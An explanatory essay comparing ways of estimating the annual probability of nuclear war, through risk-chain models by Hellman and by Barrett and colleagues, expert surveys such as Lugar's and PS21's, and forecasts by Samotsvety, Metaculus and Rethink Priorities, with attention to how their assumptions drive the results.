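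It would also help to know whether other people would have made the same choices as Petrov and Arkhipov. Petrov's judgement was a safeguard if nine out of ten officers in his place would have doubted the satellites, but luck if only one in ten would have. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark notes that armed forces stage fake alerts and dismiss people who refuse to follow launch procedures, which could make such judgement rarer. He also argues that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol and passed the warning on.

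### What ten survived crises can show

Kennedy told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war over Cuba had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put them at no more than 1 in 100. Kennedy's Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, remembered no real fear of a nuclear exchange, while his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wondered whether he would live to see another Saturday night. Scouras thinks the evidence can support either Kennedy's estimate or Bundy's. Some of the gap may come from the word "war", which need not mean nuclear war. Many writers, including Bunn, quote Kennedy's figure as the odds of nuclear war.

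No crisis since 1945 has led to nuclear use, which is some evidence about who was right. If there have been ten serious crises, each with the same chance p of nuclear use, the probability of getting through all ten without it is (1 − p)^10. The last column of the table multiplies p by the frequency of crises, ten in 81 years.

| Chance of nuclear use per crisis | Chance of ten crises without nuclear use | Annual probability |
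|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is about 35 times as likely if each crisis carried a 5% chance of it as if each was as dangerous as Kennedy thought Cuba was. But it is only 1.5 times as likely at 1% as at 5%, so it isn't enough to tell whether a typical crisis is as safe as Bundy believed. The annual probability therefore remains uncertain by a factor of five.

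The calculation also can't show that Kennedy was wrong about Cuba. If Cuba carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear use and nine other crises carried 2% each, the chance of no nuclear use in any of them is 56%, compared with 60% for ten crises at 5% each. The record therefore fits a single very dangerous crisis about as well as a series of moderately dangerous ones. The difference matters because in the first case future risk depends mostly on whether something like 1962 happens again.

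The longer a list of near misses is, the lower the average risk each one could plausibly have carried. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, of which only the Second World War led to nuclear use. If each of the other 59 had carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all of them would have been about 5%. At 1% each, it would have been 55%. The fact that none of the 59 led to nuclear use is therefore evidence that most were not very close.

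In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), Hellman compares the risk to Russian roulette. He argues that the world was pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and has been pulling it once a year during the war. With one bullet in six chambers, this means a risk of about 1.2% a year before the war and 17% a year during it. The war lasted at least three more years without nuclear use. At Hellman's rate, the chance of that was at most 58%, so it is only weak evidence against his estimate.

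### Hellman's chain of four steps

A modeller can break the path to war into steps, as engineers do for accidents at nuclear power plants, instead of assigning one probability to a whole crisis. The modeller estimates how often the path begins and multiplies that frequency by the conditional probability of each further step.

Hellman applied the method to nuclear deterrence in a 2008 paper, *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*. He considered only one path to full-scale war between the United States and Russia, a new crisis over Cuba. He explains his inputs in a Stanford course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

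| Step | Where the number comes from | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a Cuban crisis | Three events in 50 years | 6% a year | 6% a year |
| The event leads to a crisis | One of the three did | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Participants' estimates and Hellman's judgement | 10% | 50% |
| Nuclear use grows into full-scale war | Hellman's judgement | 10% | 50% |
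| Full-scale war through this path | Product of the four | 0.02% a year | 0.5% a year |

The three events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defence in eastern Europe. Only the first produced a major crisis. The number of events doesn't affect the result, since 3/50 × 1/3 is 1/50, and five events with one crisis would also give 1/50. The only historical evidence in the calculation is therefore one Cuban crisis in fifty years, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 11% a year at 95% confidence. Hellman suggests 1% to 4% as a reasonable range around his 2%, and Baum and colleagues think he should have carried such ranges through the calculation.

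The two judgement steps produce the entire 25-fold range of the result, because each varies by a factor of five. Hellman left out Bundy's estimate of 1% for nuclear use, arguing that Bundy and Dillon were too optimistic because they didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes or the battlefield weapons in Cuba. Scouras is less sure that this knowledge would have changed anyone's estimate, since the advisers could have imagined such dangers without knowing of them. Using 1% instead of 10% as the lower limit for nuclear use would reduce the bottom of Hellman's range from 0.02% to 0.002% a year, making the top 250 times the bottom.

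Hellman regards his result as a lower bound because it covers just one path. His later, better-known estimate of about 1% a year rests on a different argument, from 2020. He considers 10% a year too high because the chance of surviving sixty years at that rate would be less than 1 in 500. He considers 0.1% too low because it would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. So he settles on 1%, or roughly 0.3% to 3%.

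The years without nuclear war support Hellman's upper limit but not his lower one. He supports the lower limit with his knowledge of how deterrence could fail and with informal polls of about 1,000 people, most of whom agreed with him. The superforecasters of 2024 evidently would not agree, since their median estimate was below that limit.

### False alarms between the United States and Russia

Barrett and colleagues modelled inadvertent war in much more detail. They followed the American warning procedure and assumed that Russia's works roughly the same way. An alarm from one kind of sensor, such as a satellite, leads to a Missile Display Conference, in which staff investigate. If a second kind of sensor, usually radar, confirms the alarm, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If confidence is high, they call a Missile Attack Conference, in which the president and the defense secretary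 decide whether to launch before enemy missiles can land.

The probability of a mistaken war is roughly the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that staff pass an alarm up at each stage and by the chance that leaders then launch. Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range instead of a single value. They drew a value from each range, calculated the result and repeated this 10,000 times. For alarms, they used American data from 1977 to 1983, when each year had between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. For the annual chance of a US–Russian crisis, they used Hellman's figures, with 2% as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum.

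The median was 0.9% a year, the mean was 2%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to about 1%.

The time available to check an alarm matters a great deal. Barrett and colleagues assumed that staff take an average of 3.5 minutes (their most likely value) to recognise a false alarm as false, and that the chance of still being unsure after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). If an attack seemed to come from land-based missiles in the United States during a crisis, Russian leaders would have about 16 minutes to decide, and the chance that the alarm would still be unresolved by then is 1%. If it seemed to come from a submarine near the Russian coast, they would have almost no time, and the alarm would almost certainly remain unresolved. At an average of 143 initial alarms a year, each country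 would have about eight during a three-week crisis, and several would probably go unresolved.

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of whether leaders would launch after a false warning. In the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to their paper, Barrett and colleagues explain that they found no historical case of a false attack warning reaching a leader during a crisis. They therefore treated every probability of launch from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian rocket, which did not lead to a nuclear launch. That gives an average of 1 in 3, the same as Laplace's rule of succession.

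The effect of these assumptions is easy to check for crises. Averaged over Barrett and colleagues' inputs, the chance of a crisis is about 2.7% a year. Multiplying that by a 50% chance that leaders in a crisis would launch on a false warning gives 1.3%, close to the model's mean of about 1% when only crises are dangerous, so the detailed treatment of sensors and conferences changes the result very little. If leaders would launch only 5% of the time, the product falls to 0.13%. Barrett and colleagues do not claim to know which figure is nearer the truth. They say their method probably overstates some probabilities, while the failures they left out would raise the estimate. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to any single output.

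A record with fewer false alarms doesn't lower the estimated risk of nuclear war proportionally. Barrett and colleagues used the number of alarms that staff had already stopped to estimate the chance that staff would pass one up to the leaders. Fewer past alarms give less evidence that staff are good at stopping them, so the estimated chance of failure per alarm goes up. The same reasoning applies to lists of near misses.

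These problems should affect comparisons between policies less than they affect the absolute numbers. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that one country kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, giving leaders more time to recognise a false alarm, the median estimate fell from 0.9% to 0.5% a year. It fell to 0.3% when both countries did so. Keeping both countries' missiles off alert half the time, without either side being able to tell when, also reduced the estimated risk by about half.

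The agreement between this model's median and Hellman's 1% is weak evidence for either figure. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, so the two estimates are not independent. The figures also cover different events. Hellman's 1% includes every cause of a full-scale war, so if 0.9% came from false alarms, almost nothing would be left for deliberate attacks and for conventional wars that get out of control. Both estimates could still be right within their wide ranges.

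### Fourteen scenarios without a number

Baum and colleagues tried to include every path to nuclear war between states. Their model has two branches. In one, a state knows that it isn't under nuclear attack but chooses to strike first. In the other, it wrongly thinks that it is under nuclear attack. The annual rate of nuclear war is

λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

where λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a first strike, P_T is the chance that such a threat does so, λ_F is the yearly rate of false beliefs about a nuclear attack, and P_F is the chance that a false belief leads to a launch.

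The branches divide into 14 scenarios. In six, a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis short of war escalates to a first strike, either on purpose or by mistake. In four, a state mistakes a nuclear explosion for an enemy attack when the cause was an accident at home, an accident abroad, an unauthorised detonation or terrorists with their own bomb. The last four are false alarms caused by military exercises, other events such as the Norwegian rocket, human error and faulty technology.

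The 60 incidents that Baum and colleagues collected could supply the rates. They chose not to estimate a probability from them, because it would have required "considerable guesswork" and would probably have been quite wrong. An estimate would depend on how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. Even classifying the incidents takes judgement. Baum and colleagues counted the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber in Greenland, which is Danish territory, as an accident on home soil, and they found no case of a near detonation by accident on foreign soil. They also found no case of unintended escalation from a proxy war. For scenarios with no incidents, an estimator would have to choose a prior, as with the record of years without nuclear war.

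Baum and colleagues expect their list to include a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents, because the United States is relatively open about its nuclear history and researchers have studied it thoroughly. Counting entries would therefore make the United States look more accident-prone than countries that publish nothing.

### How much the models can bear

Secrecy affects every count of near misses. Aghlani, in a commentary also titled *Too Close for Comfort*, argues that governments hide embarrassing incidents and that others probably remain unknown. Outsiders learned about the B-59 torpedo only forty years later, and NORAD has not published its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

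How much the discovery of more crises would raise an estimate depends on where its chance of nuclear use per crisis comes from. If archives revealed ten secret crises on top of the ten in the example above, an estimator who kept the chance at 5% per crisis would double the annual probability from 0.6% to 1.2%. An estimator who used Laplace's rule would lower the chance per crisis, because none of the secret crises led to nuclear use either, and the annual probability would rise only from 1.0% to 1.1%. New facts about a known crisis can matter more. The torpedo gave people a reason to think that Cuba had been more dangerous than Bundy believed.

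The models also treat some uncertainties as independent that probably aren't. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each is conditional on the steps before it, but the same unknown facts affect several steps. For example, a leader reckless enough to use one nuclear weapon may also be more likely to use hundreds. Suppose the last two probabilities in Hellman's chain are each equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Their product averages 9% if they vary independently and 13% if they are always both low or both high. The correlation raises the estimate by less than half, which is small compared with the 25-fold uncertainty in the inputs.

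A more serious dependence is between crises and false alarms. In normal times, NORAD wanted signals from two kinds of sensor before it had high confidence in an attack. It gave equal weight to intelligence about the enemy's intentions, so in a tense crisis that intelligence could replace one of the signals, and a single false alarm might be enough. Staff might even interpret a broken sensor as sabotage and so as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues included this effect, but they assumed that crises begin at a fixed rate, regardless of what leaders do. They also assumed that terrorists would not time a nuclear attack to coincide with a crisis, although terrorists who wanted to start a war would have good reason to.

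Both models leave out some paths to nuclear war entirely. Hellman left out Taiwan, Korea and the Baltic states, and neither he nor Barrett and colleagues included India and Pakistan. Neither model covers a conventional war in which one side unintentionally damages the other's nuclear forces. Acton (2018) describes how this could happen. Nuclear and conventional forces sometimes share bases and communication systems, and China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on such shared targets. A government that lost part of its warning system this way might think a nuclear attack was imminent.

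The models could reasonably be treated as lower bounds if their inputs were right, because missing paths can only add to the risk. But a single conditional probability set too high can outweigh several missing paths. Barrett and colleagues, for example, use a uniform prior for launches in a crisis, though few people who have studied the decisions of 1962 would give even odds that a leader would start a nuclear war over a single uncertain warning. Their alarm data are also more than forty years old. Sensors have improved since then, and Bunn warns that artificial intelligence may change the conditions under which leaders decide, in ways that people mostly don't understand.

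All three models therefore depend on the unknown probability that people in a severe crisis will go on to use nuclear weapons. Hellman based it on his own judgement and the recollections of Kennedy's advisers, Barrett and colleagues used a deliberately uninformative range, and Baum and colleagues gave no value. Scouras notes that intuitive estimates of nuclear risk tend to cluster around 1% and 50%, which suggests that people can distinguish little more than "unlikely" from "could go either way". In Hellman's model, choosing 50% instead of 1% for the step from crisis to nuclear use makes the final estimate fifty times higher. Forecasters who multiplied the probabilities of similar steps to estimate the risk to London, and participants in the Carnegie Endowment's escalation workshops, also had to rely on their own judgement for this probability.

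## Surveys of nuclear specialists

The models of crises and false alarms all depend on someone's judgement about what frightened leaders would do. A simpler approach is to ask informed people directly for the final probability. Between 1997 and 2015, four groups gave typical answers ranging from about 0.3% to 2.2% a year. The groups were estimating the probability of different events, and none was a random sample of nuclear specialists.

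### What the groups answered

The oldest figures come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who put long-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 as a sideline to his research on expert political judgement. Williams and colleagues write that both panels estimated the probability of nuclear war, but *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that only the 1997 panel did. That panel estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, other than as a warning shot. Tetlock counted 11 of its members as specialists because they had written about nuclear weapons or their spread to new countries.

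| Period | 11 specialists, mean | Annual figure | 23 others, mean | Annual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.51% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.46% | 18% | 0.79% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.68% | 30% | 0.71% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.51% | 42% | 0.54% |

The specialists' answers are consistent with each other. A constant 5% chance per decade gives 40% over a century, which matches their estimate. The other panellists' 13% per decade would give 75% over a century, yet they estimated 42%. They may have expected the world to become safer, but Tetlock and colleagues found a similar pattern in the panels' other forecasts, where most people raised their first estimate too little for longer periods.

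The scale was crude, however. Panellists answered in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round any probability below 5% down to zero. If all eleven specialists answered, their mean of 5% for the next ten years implies that at least five put zero, and it is very unlikely that all of those thought nuclear war impossible.

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) produced much higher estimates. Senator Lugar approached 132 people whose opinions he valued, from the political left and right, leaving out officials then serving in the US administration. The 85 who replied included General Norman Schwarzkopf and the disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack was 10% over five years and 20% over ten. The means were 16.4% and 29.2%, because some people gave very high answers, including four who were certain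 that an attack would come within ten years.

Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. He estimated that the combined chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack might be as high as 70% over ten years. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) lists later publications that used the survey, including a news post by the environmental foundation Bellona that reported the combined figure as a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act.

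Participants in the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford put the chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people by 2100 at 30%, and the chance that they would kill a billion at 10%. Their estimates for nuclear terrorism were 15% and 1%. Lugar's respondents had thought, by almost four to one, that terrorists were more likely than governments to carry out a nuclear attack. The two groups may not have disagreed much, because Lugar asked about any nuclear explosion, and a terrorist bomb is unlikely to kill a million people.

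In 2015 the think tank PS21 asked 50 specialists how likely it was that a nuclear conflict between great powers would kill more people than the Second World War (about 80 million) within 20 years. Later summaries give their answer as either 5% or 6.8%. The median was 5%, and the 6.8% that PS21 (2015) announced is the midpoint between that median and a mean of 8.53%. PS21's full report seems to have swapped the labels for mean and median in most rows, since most of its "means" are round numbers and its "medians" are not. Williams and colleagues describe the period once as 25 years and once as running to 2030, rather than as 20 years. Over 20 years, the median converts to 0.26% a year and the published 6.8% to 0.35%.

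*Is the risk of nuclear war rising?* (Apps 2015) gives the panel's results for particular conflicts. The last column divides the probability of a nuclear exchange by the probability of any war between the same countries, which shows roughly how often the specialists expected such a war to turn nuclear. This figure is approximate because dividing two group averages is not the same as averaging each person's ratio.

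| Conflict, over 20 years | Any war | Nuclear exchange | Implied chance that a war turns nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 40% | 9% | 23% |
| Iran and its adversaries | 27% | 6% | 22% |
| NATO and Russia | 22% | 4% | 18% |
| United States and China | 17% | 2% | 12% |
| North Korea and the United States | 17% | 6% | 35% |

The panel considered nuclear escalation far more likely than Bundy did when, years after the Cuban missile crisis, he put the odds at no more than 1 in 100. Specialists can also agree that the danger is growing without estimating its probability. NTI's *Rising Nuclear Dangers*, another 2015 survey, found that nearly all its American, Russian and European respondents thought worsening relations had made nuclear use more likely, though still improbable.

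### Where official estimates come from

US government estimates also come from individual judgements and are harder to trace, though they look more authoritative. The list that ajj compiled identifies a document behind each one. The estimate of 10% a year for the start of the Cold War comes from a 1953 journal article on war damage insurance by Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, rather than from a government finding.

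The range of 0.5% to 2% for the 1960s and 1970s comes mainly from a 1972 report by Jack Greene of the US Office of Civil Defense. Greene reports a consensus of 1% at RAND in the early 1960s. In 1970, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1%, while the Office of Civil Defense had a median of 1% and a mean of 2%. The top of the range is four times the bottom partly because the top is a mean and the bottom is a median. ajj also reaches about 1% by taking a one-in-three chance of war over Cuba from Kennedy's estimate and spreading it across 38 years. Scouras, whose *Framing the Questions* is the source for Kennedy's estimate, doubts that it can be used this way.

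The later figures are even less direct. FEMA's "0.1% or less" appears in a 1983 planning guide and gives only an upper limit. In 2007 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged nuclear war to be 10 to 100 times less likely than nuclear terrorism, for which it used a 2005 estimate of 30% in ten years. This implies a risk of nuclear war of about 0.03% to 0.3% a year. The 30% looks very much like the mean answer in Lugar's survey. If so, the board's estimate for war between states depends on 79 people's answers about the risk of any nuclear attack, and most of them expected terrorists to carry out such an attack.

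ajj derived another figure from Coast Guard documents. The Coast Guard scored the risk from an attack by a state at 1,647 points and the risk from a transfer of weapons of mass destruction at 34,220, with equally severe consequences. It put the annual chance of a transfer at 5%, so the chance of an attack is 1,647/34,220 × 5%, or 0.24%. This agrees with the specialists' median of 2024 by coincidence, since it would double if the Coast Guard had assumed 10% for transfers.

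The fall in estimates from 10% to 0.1% during the Cold War is weak evidence that the danger shrank a hundredfold, because different people made the estimates using different methods and no agency repeated the same question over the whole period.

### The share of people who expect a war

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, has surveyed its network about the coming decade every year since 2022. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reported that 48% of 357 respondents expected nuclear use within ten years, up from 37% in the previous edition. In the newest edition the share fell to 22%. Respondents had become less worried about Russia, North Korea, terrorists and Israel, but the share expecting the United States to use a nuclear weapon rose from 5% to 8%.

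Such shares give only a range for the group's average probability of nuclear use. Suppose respondents "expect" nuclear use if they think it at least 50% likely. If 48% expect it, the average could be as low as 24%, with those respondents at 50% and everyone else at zero, or as high as 74%, with those respondents at 100% and everyone else just below 50%. If 22% expect it, the average could be anywhere from 11% to 61%. The average could therefore have risen even as the share fell from 48% to 22%.

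Lugar asked for probabilities, and nine of the 82 people who answered his five-year question put the risk of an attack at 50% or more. A yes-or-no survey of the same people would probably have reported that 11% expected an attack, but the mean of their estimates was 16.4% and the median was 10%.

In the newest Atlantic Council survey, more than 40% of respondents expected a world war among great powers by 2036, while only 22% expected any nuclear use. At least 18% must therefore have expected a world war in which nobody uses a nuclear weapon.

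Public polls are even harder to convert into probabilities. YouGov asked American adults how likely "we" were to get into a nuclear war within ten years. According to Williams and colleagues, the share answering "very likely" or "fairly likely" rose from 34% in February 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, to 67% in February 2024. But "fairly likely" has no agreed numerical value. In a 2018 survey, readers interpreted the similar phrase "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%. The 67% therefore can't be used to set a lower limit like the one for the Atlantic Council's respondents. When Williams and colleagues asked a sample of Americans for a number, the median was 10% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. A nuclear catastrophe is a much narrower event, but the gap suggests that many people who call nuclear war likely do not mean that it is more likely than not.

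In a 2023 Russian poll, 71% of respondents said there was a threat of military conflict involving nuclear weapons. Someone who put the risk at 1% a year could reasonably have agreed.

### How the forecasts turned out

The ten-year period in Lugar's survey ended in early 2015 without a nuclear attack. This outcome had an 80% chance if the true risk was 20%, and a 100% chance if there was no risk, so it lowers the odds of a 20% risk relative to no risk by only a fifth. Only the four respondents who had been certain of an attack were proved wrong, and the mean estimate without them was still about 25%.

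All 79 respondents forecast the same event, so there was only one outcome to check their forecasts against, and multiplying their probabilities together would be a mistake. On average, they gave a 71% chance of a decade without an attack, while someone who put the risk at 2% gave a 98% chance. After a decade without an attack, a person who initially trusted both forecasts equally should give the group's forecast a weight of about 42%.

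Forecasts of several events provide a stronger test than a single forecast. Besides a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, Lugar's respondents gave median probabilities of 20% for a major biological attack by terrorists and 40% for a dirty bomb that affected a large part of a city. None of the three happened. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all three was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 38%. The forecasts probably implied a higher chance, because the same terrorist groups might have attempted more than one kind of attack.

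The best evidence that the group was too pessimistic is its forecasts of new nuclear states. The median respondent expected four within ten years and six within twenty. The only candidate since then is North Korea, which tested its first weapon in 2006. If new nuclear states appeared independently at the rate the group expected, the chance of seeing no more than one would have been 9% over ten years and 2% over twenty. Only eight of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question expected fewer than two. One respondent joked about the group's "pessimistic findings" in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). The forecasts are a good reason to lower the group's estimate of the risk of an attack somewhat, though they don't prove that estimate was too high.

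Some specialists thought at the time that their colleagues were too pessimistic. In Arms Control Wonk (2007), an arms control blogger argued that Garwin's estimate of a 20% annual risk of nuclear terrorism was about ten times too high. At 2% a year, close to the Lugar median, there would have been a 68% chance of no attack in the 19 years since. The absence of an attack is therefore quite compatible with the blogger's figure, but it almost rules out Garwin's.

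PS21's panel did rather well on conventional war. Its probabilities for the five conflicts in the table add up to an expected 1.2 wars over twenty years, and two had happened by 2025, one between India and Pakistan and one between Iran and its adversaries. The panel's estimates imply about a 60% chance that neither would turn nuclear, and neither did, so these wars are only slight evidence that the specialists overestimated the risk of escalation.

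Tetlock and colleagues scored the 1988 and 1997 panels more systematically. Both panels had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and the 1997 panel also forecast border changes and secessions. They used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

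The specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than the others did, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, and they also missed fewer of the countries that did go nuclear. They beat a simple forecast that used the actual frequency of such events. Specialists in borders and secessions had no advantage in their own subjects, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Nuclear specialists probably did better because a weapons programme takes years and requires reactors or enrichment plants that they know how to assess, while a secession can depend on a sudden political collapse.

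Specialists also scored better on nuclear war over the first 25 years, but only because they had given it lower probabilities and it didn't happen. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Twenty-five years without nuclear use were only 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' estimate of 11% as under the others' estimate of 18%. Skill at forecasting proliferation is therefore little help in deciding whose estimate of nuclear war to trust, and the two groups' estimates for 50 years are almost identical.

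Opinions about deterrence explained much more of the disagreement. Panellists who considered deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for the ten-year forecasts to 0.77 for the hundred-year ones. They also counted more occasions when the Cold War nearly became nuclear. But their views on deterrence did not correlate with their forecasts of proliferation. People who thought luck had kept the near misses from becoming nuclear war expected more danger than people who credited the safeguards, and 25 years without a nuclear war were not enough to show which group was right.

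Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their panels were small and that the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

### Who answers, and who enters the field

People who think nuclear war is likely have a stronger reason to spend their careers preventing it. If worry attracts people to the field, specialists' estimates could be high before they learn anything from their work. Suppose that 60% of students think the annual risk is 0.1% and 40% think it is 1%, and that the worried students are three times as likely to become specialists. Two-thirds of the new specialists will then think the risk is 1%. The median estimate will be 0.1% among the students and 1% among the new specialists, although nobody has changed their mind. The means will differ less, at 0.46% and 0.7%.

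Lugar's respondents fit this account. Of the 84 who answered a question about spending, 66 wanted their country to spend more on stopping the spread of dangerous weapons, and none wanted it to spend less. Lugar had co-founded the main American programme for securing Soviet weapons. But people could also come to favour more spending by studying the danger, so the answers don't show that the respondents were worried before they entered the field.

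In Tetlock's panels, specialists put the ten-year risk of nuclear war at 5%, while the other participants put it at 13%. The specialists also overestimated proliferation less, even though Tetlock and his colleagues had considered the possibility that specialists exaggerate threats because their careers depend on them. In 2024, the specialists' median was five times that of the superforecasters but half that of the American public. Because specialists were less worried than the public, worry about nuclear war is probably not the main thing that sets them apart.

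The profession also attracts people for opposite reasons. A military officer who maintains a nuclear force needs some confidence that deterrence works, while a campaigner for disarmament is likely to doubt it. A survey's median can therefore depend on how many of each it includes. PS21 surveyed only 50 people, including serving and former military officials, professors, and specialists in insurance and risk, so a few more from one group could have noticeably changed the result.

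The Atlantic Council's sample has a different bias. *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) describes the respondents as experts from the organisation's own network and says its purpose is to provoke thought, not to predict. Of the 447 people who gave their citizenship, 231 were American and eleven were Colombian, but only four were Indian, two Pakistani, one Chinese and none Russian. About three-quarters of respondents were men, and a similar share were over 50. Most were not nuclear specialists. The change from 48% to 22% may partly reflect who happened to reply each year.

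Better evidence on selection would require asking students for their estimates before they choose a field and again after they have worked in it. If future specialists already gave higher estimates than their classmates, their earlier worry would explain part of the gap between specialists and other forecasters. If their estimates rose only after years of work, the cause could be either knowledge or the influence of colleagues.

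## Estimates by forecasting teams, platforms and markets

Forecasting teams choose members for their accuracy on past questions, whatever their profession, which avoids the selection bias that comes from who becomes a nuclear specialist. But none of those questions ended in nuclear use, so forecasters still have to decide how much to trust history, models and specialists.

### How Rodriguez blended her estimate

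In 2019, Rethink Priorities published Rodriguez's estimate of a 0.38% chance per year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The estimate draws on Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model (0.9%), the PS21 specialists' estimate (0.24%) and a 2018 forecast by Good Judgment Inc.'s superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a state would kill at least one person with a nuclear weapon before 2021, and a 3% chance that such an attack, if it happened, would kill someone in Russia. Multiplying the two gives 0.03% for the whole period, or about 0.01% a year.

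The average of 0.9%, 0.24% and 0.01% is 0.38%, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the false-alarm model's 0.9%. That estimate also contradicts the superforecasters' 0.01%, because it covers only false alarms but is ninety times their estimate for roughly all nuclear wars between the two countries.

Many forecasters would instead have taken the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Multiplying the three odds, taking the cube root and converting back to a probability gives 0.13%, a third of Rodriguez's figure. An ordinary average depends mostly on the highest estimate, but very low estimates affect a geometric mean as much as very high ones. If the superforecasters' figure had been 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the ordinary average would still be 0.38%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.06%. Hardly anyone can tell a risk of 0.01% from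 one of 0.001%, so the choice of average matters a great deal for rare events.

### London in March 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led several groups to make new forecasts. Metaculus, a website whose members forecast public events, recruited 13 people, most of whom ranked in the top 2% of its forecasters. According to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), their median estimate on 24 March was a 0.35% chance that, before the end of the year, there would be a full-scale nuclear exchange in which the United States and Russia each launched at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies. That is equivalent to about 0.45% a year. The forecasters thought a false alarm or accident was a more likely cause than deliberate escalation.

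Two weeks earlier, Samotsvety (2022), a small team of forecasters, had estimated how likely someone who stayed in London was to die in a nuclear explosion within the next month. Five members and three outside forecasters broke the question into four steps, and their combined estimate was 24 in a million. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America who had worked on the New START arms control treaty for the US Senate, then published a critique with his own figure for each step.

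| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO have a nuclear exchange in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, an informed person has not been able to leave | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| If so, a person in central London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Death from staying in London | 24 in a million | 370 in a million | about 15 |

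The two sides nearly agree on the first step, the only one that resembles the annual probabilities in other studies. Most of the fifteenfold gap comes from their disagreement about whether escalation can be controlled and whether people could leave in time.

Samotsvety's forecasters considered Rodriguez's 0.38% too high as a starting point, because governments had found new ways to defuse crises since the Cold War and had learned from close calls. They then raised their estimate to the equivalent of 0.8% a year because of the war in Ukraine. One member, Nuño Sempere, reached almost the same figure from the historical record. He applied Laplace's rule to the period from 1953, his starting date for Russian nuclear weapons, to 2022, which gives a probability of 1/71 a year. He thinks the rule tends to overestimate, so he halved the result to get 0.059% a month, or about 0.7% a year.

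Scoblic objected that the crisis method they cited, a hotline between the two leaders, dates from 1963. He added that several arms control treaties had collapsed since the Cold War, and that lessons from close calls help only if Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had learned them. He would have raised the 0.38% to 0.65% even without the invasion. For the month itself, he first estimated the chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO, because the two have a long history of avoiding one. He gave such a war a 5% chance of starting within a year and a 25% chance of turning nuclear, which makes the risk of nuclear war 1.25% a year, or 0.10% a month. He noted that the risk would be lower until conventional fighting began, so his figure for the first month is probably a little high.

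Samotsvety put the chance of a strike on London at 18% because its forecasters thought leaders could stop at every stage of escalation, and because Britain, unlike the countries of northern Europe, has nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They thought Putin would be more likely to use one small weapon against a military target while keeping in touch with Washington. Scoblic replied that 18% means an 82% chance that a nuclear war in Europe would spare London. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War, with little data, about whether anyone could control such a war. Russian doctrine includes political centres among its targets, and each side would have reason to fire first if it feared losing its weapons on the ground. Scoblic also quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said that an annual exercise in 2018 "ends bad", meaning in global nuclear war. Scoblic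 thought 50% would be reasonable for London but settled on 65%.

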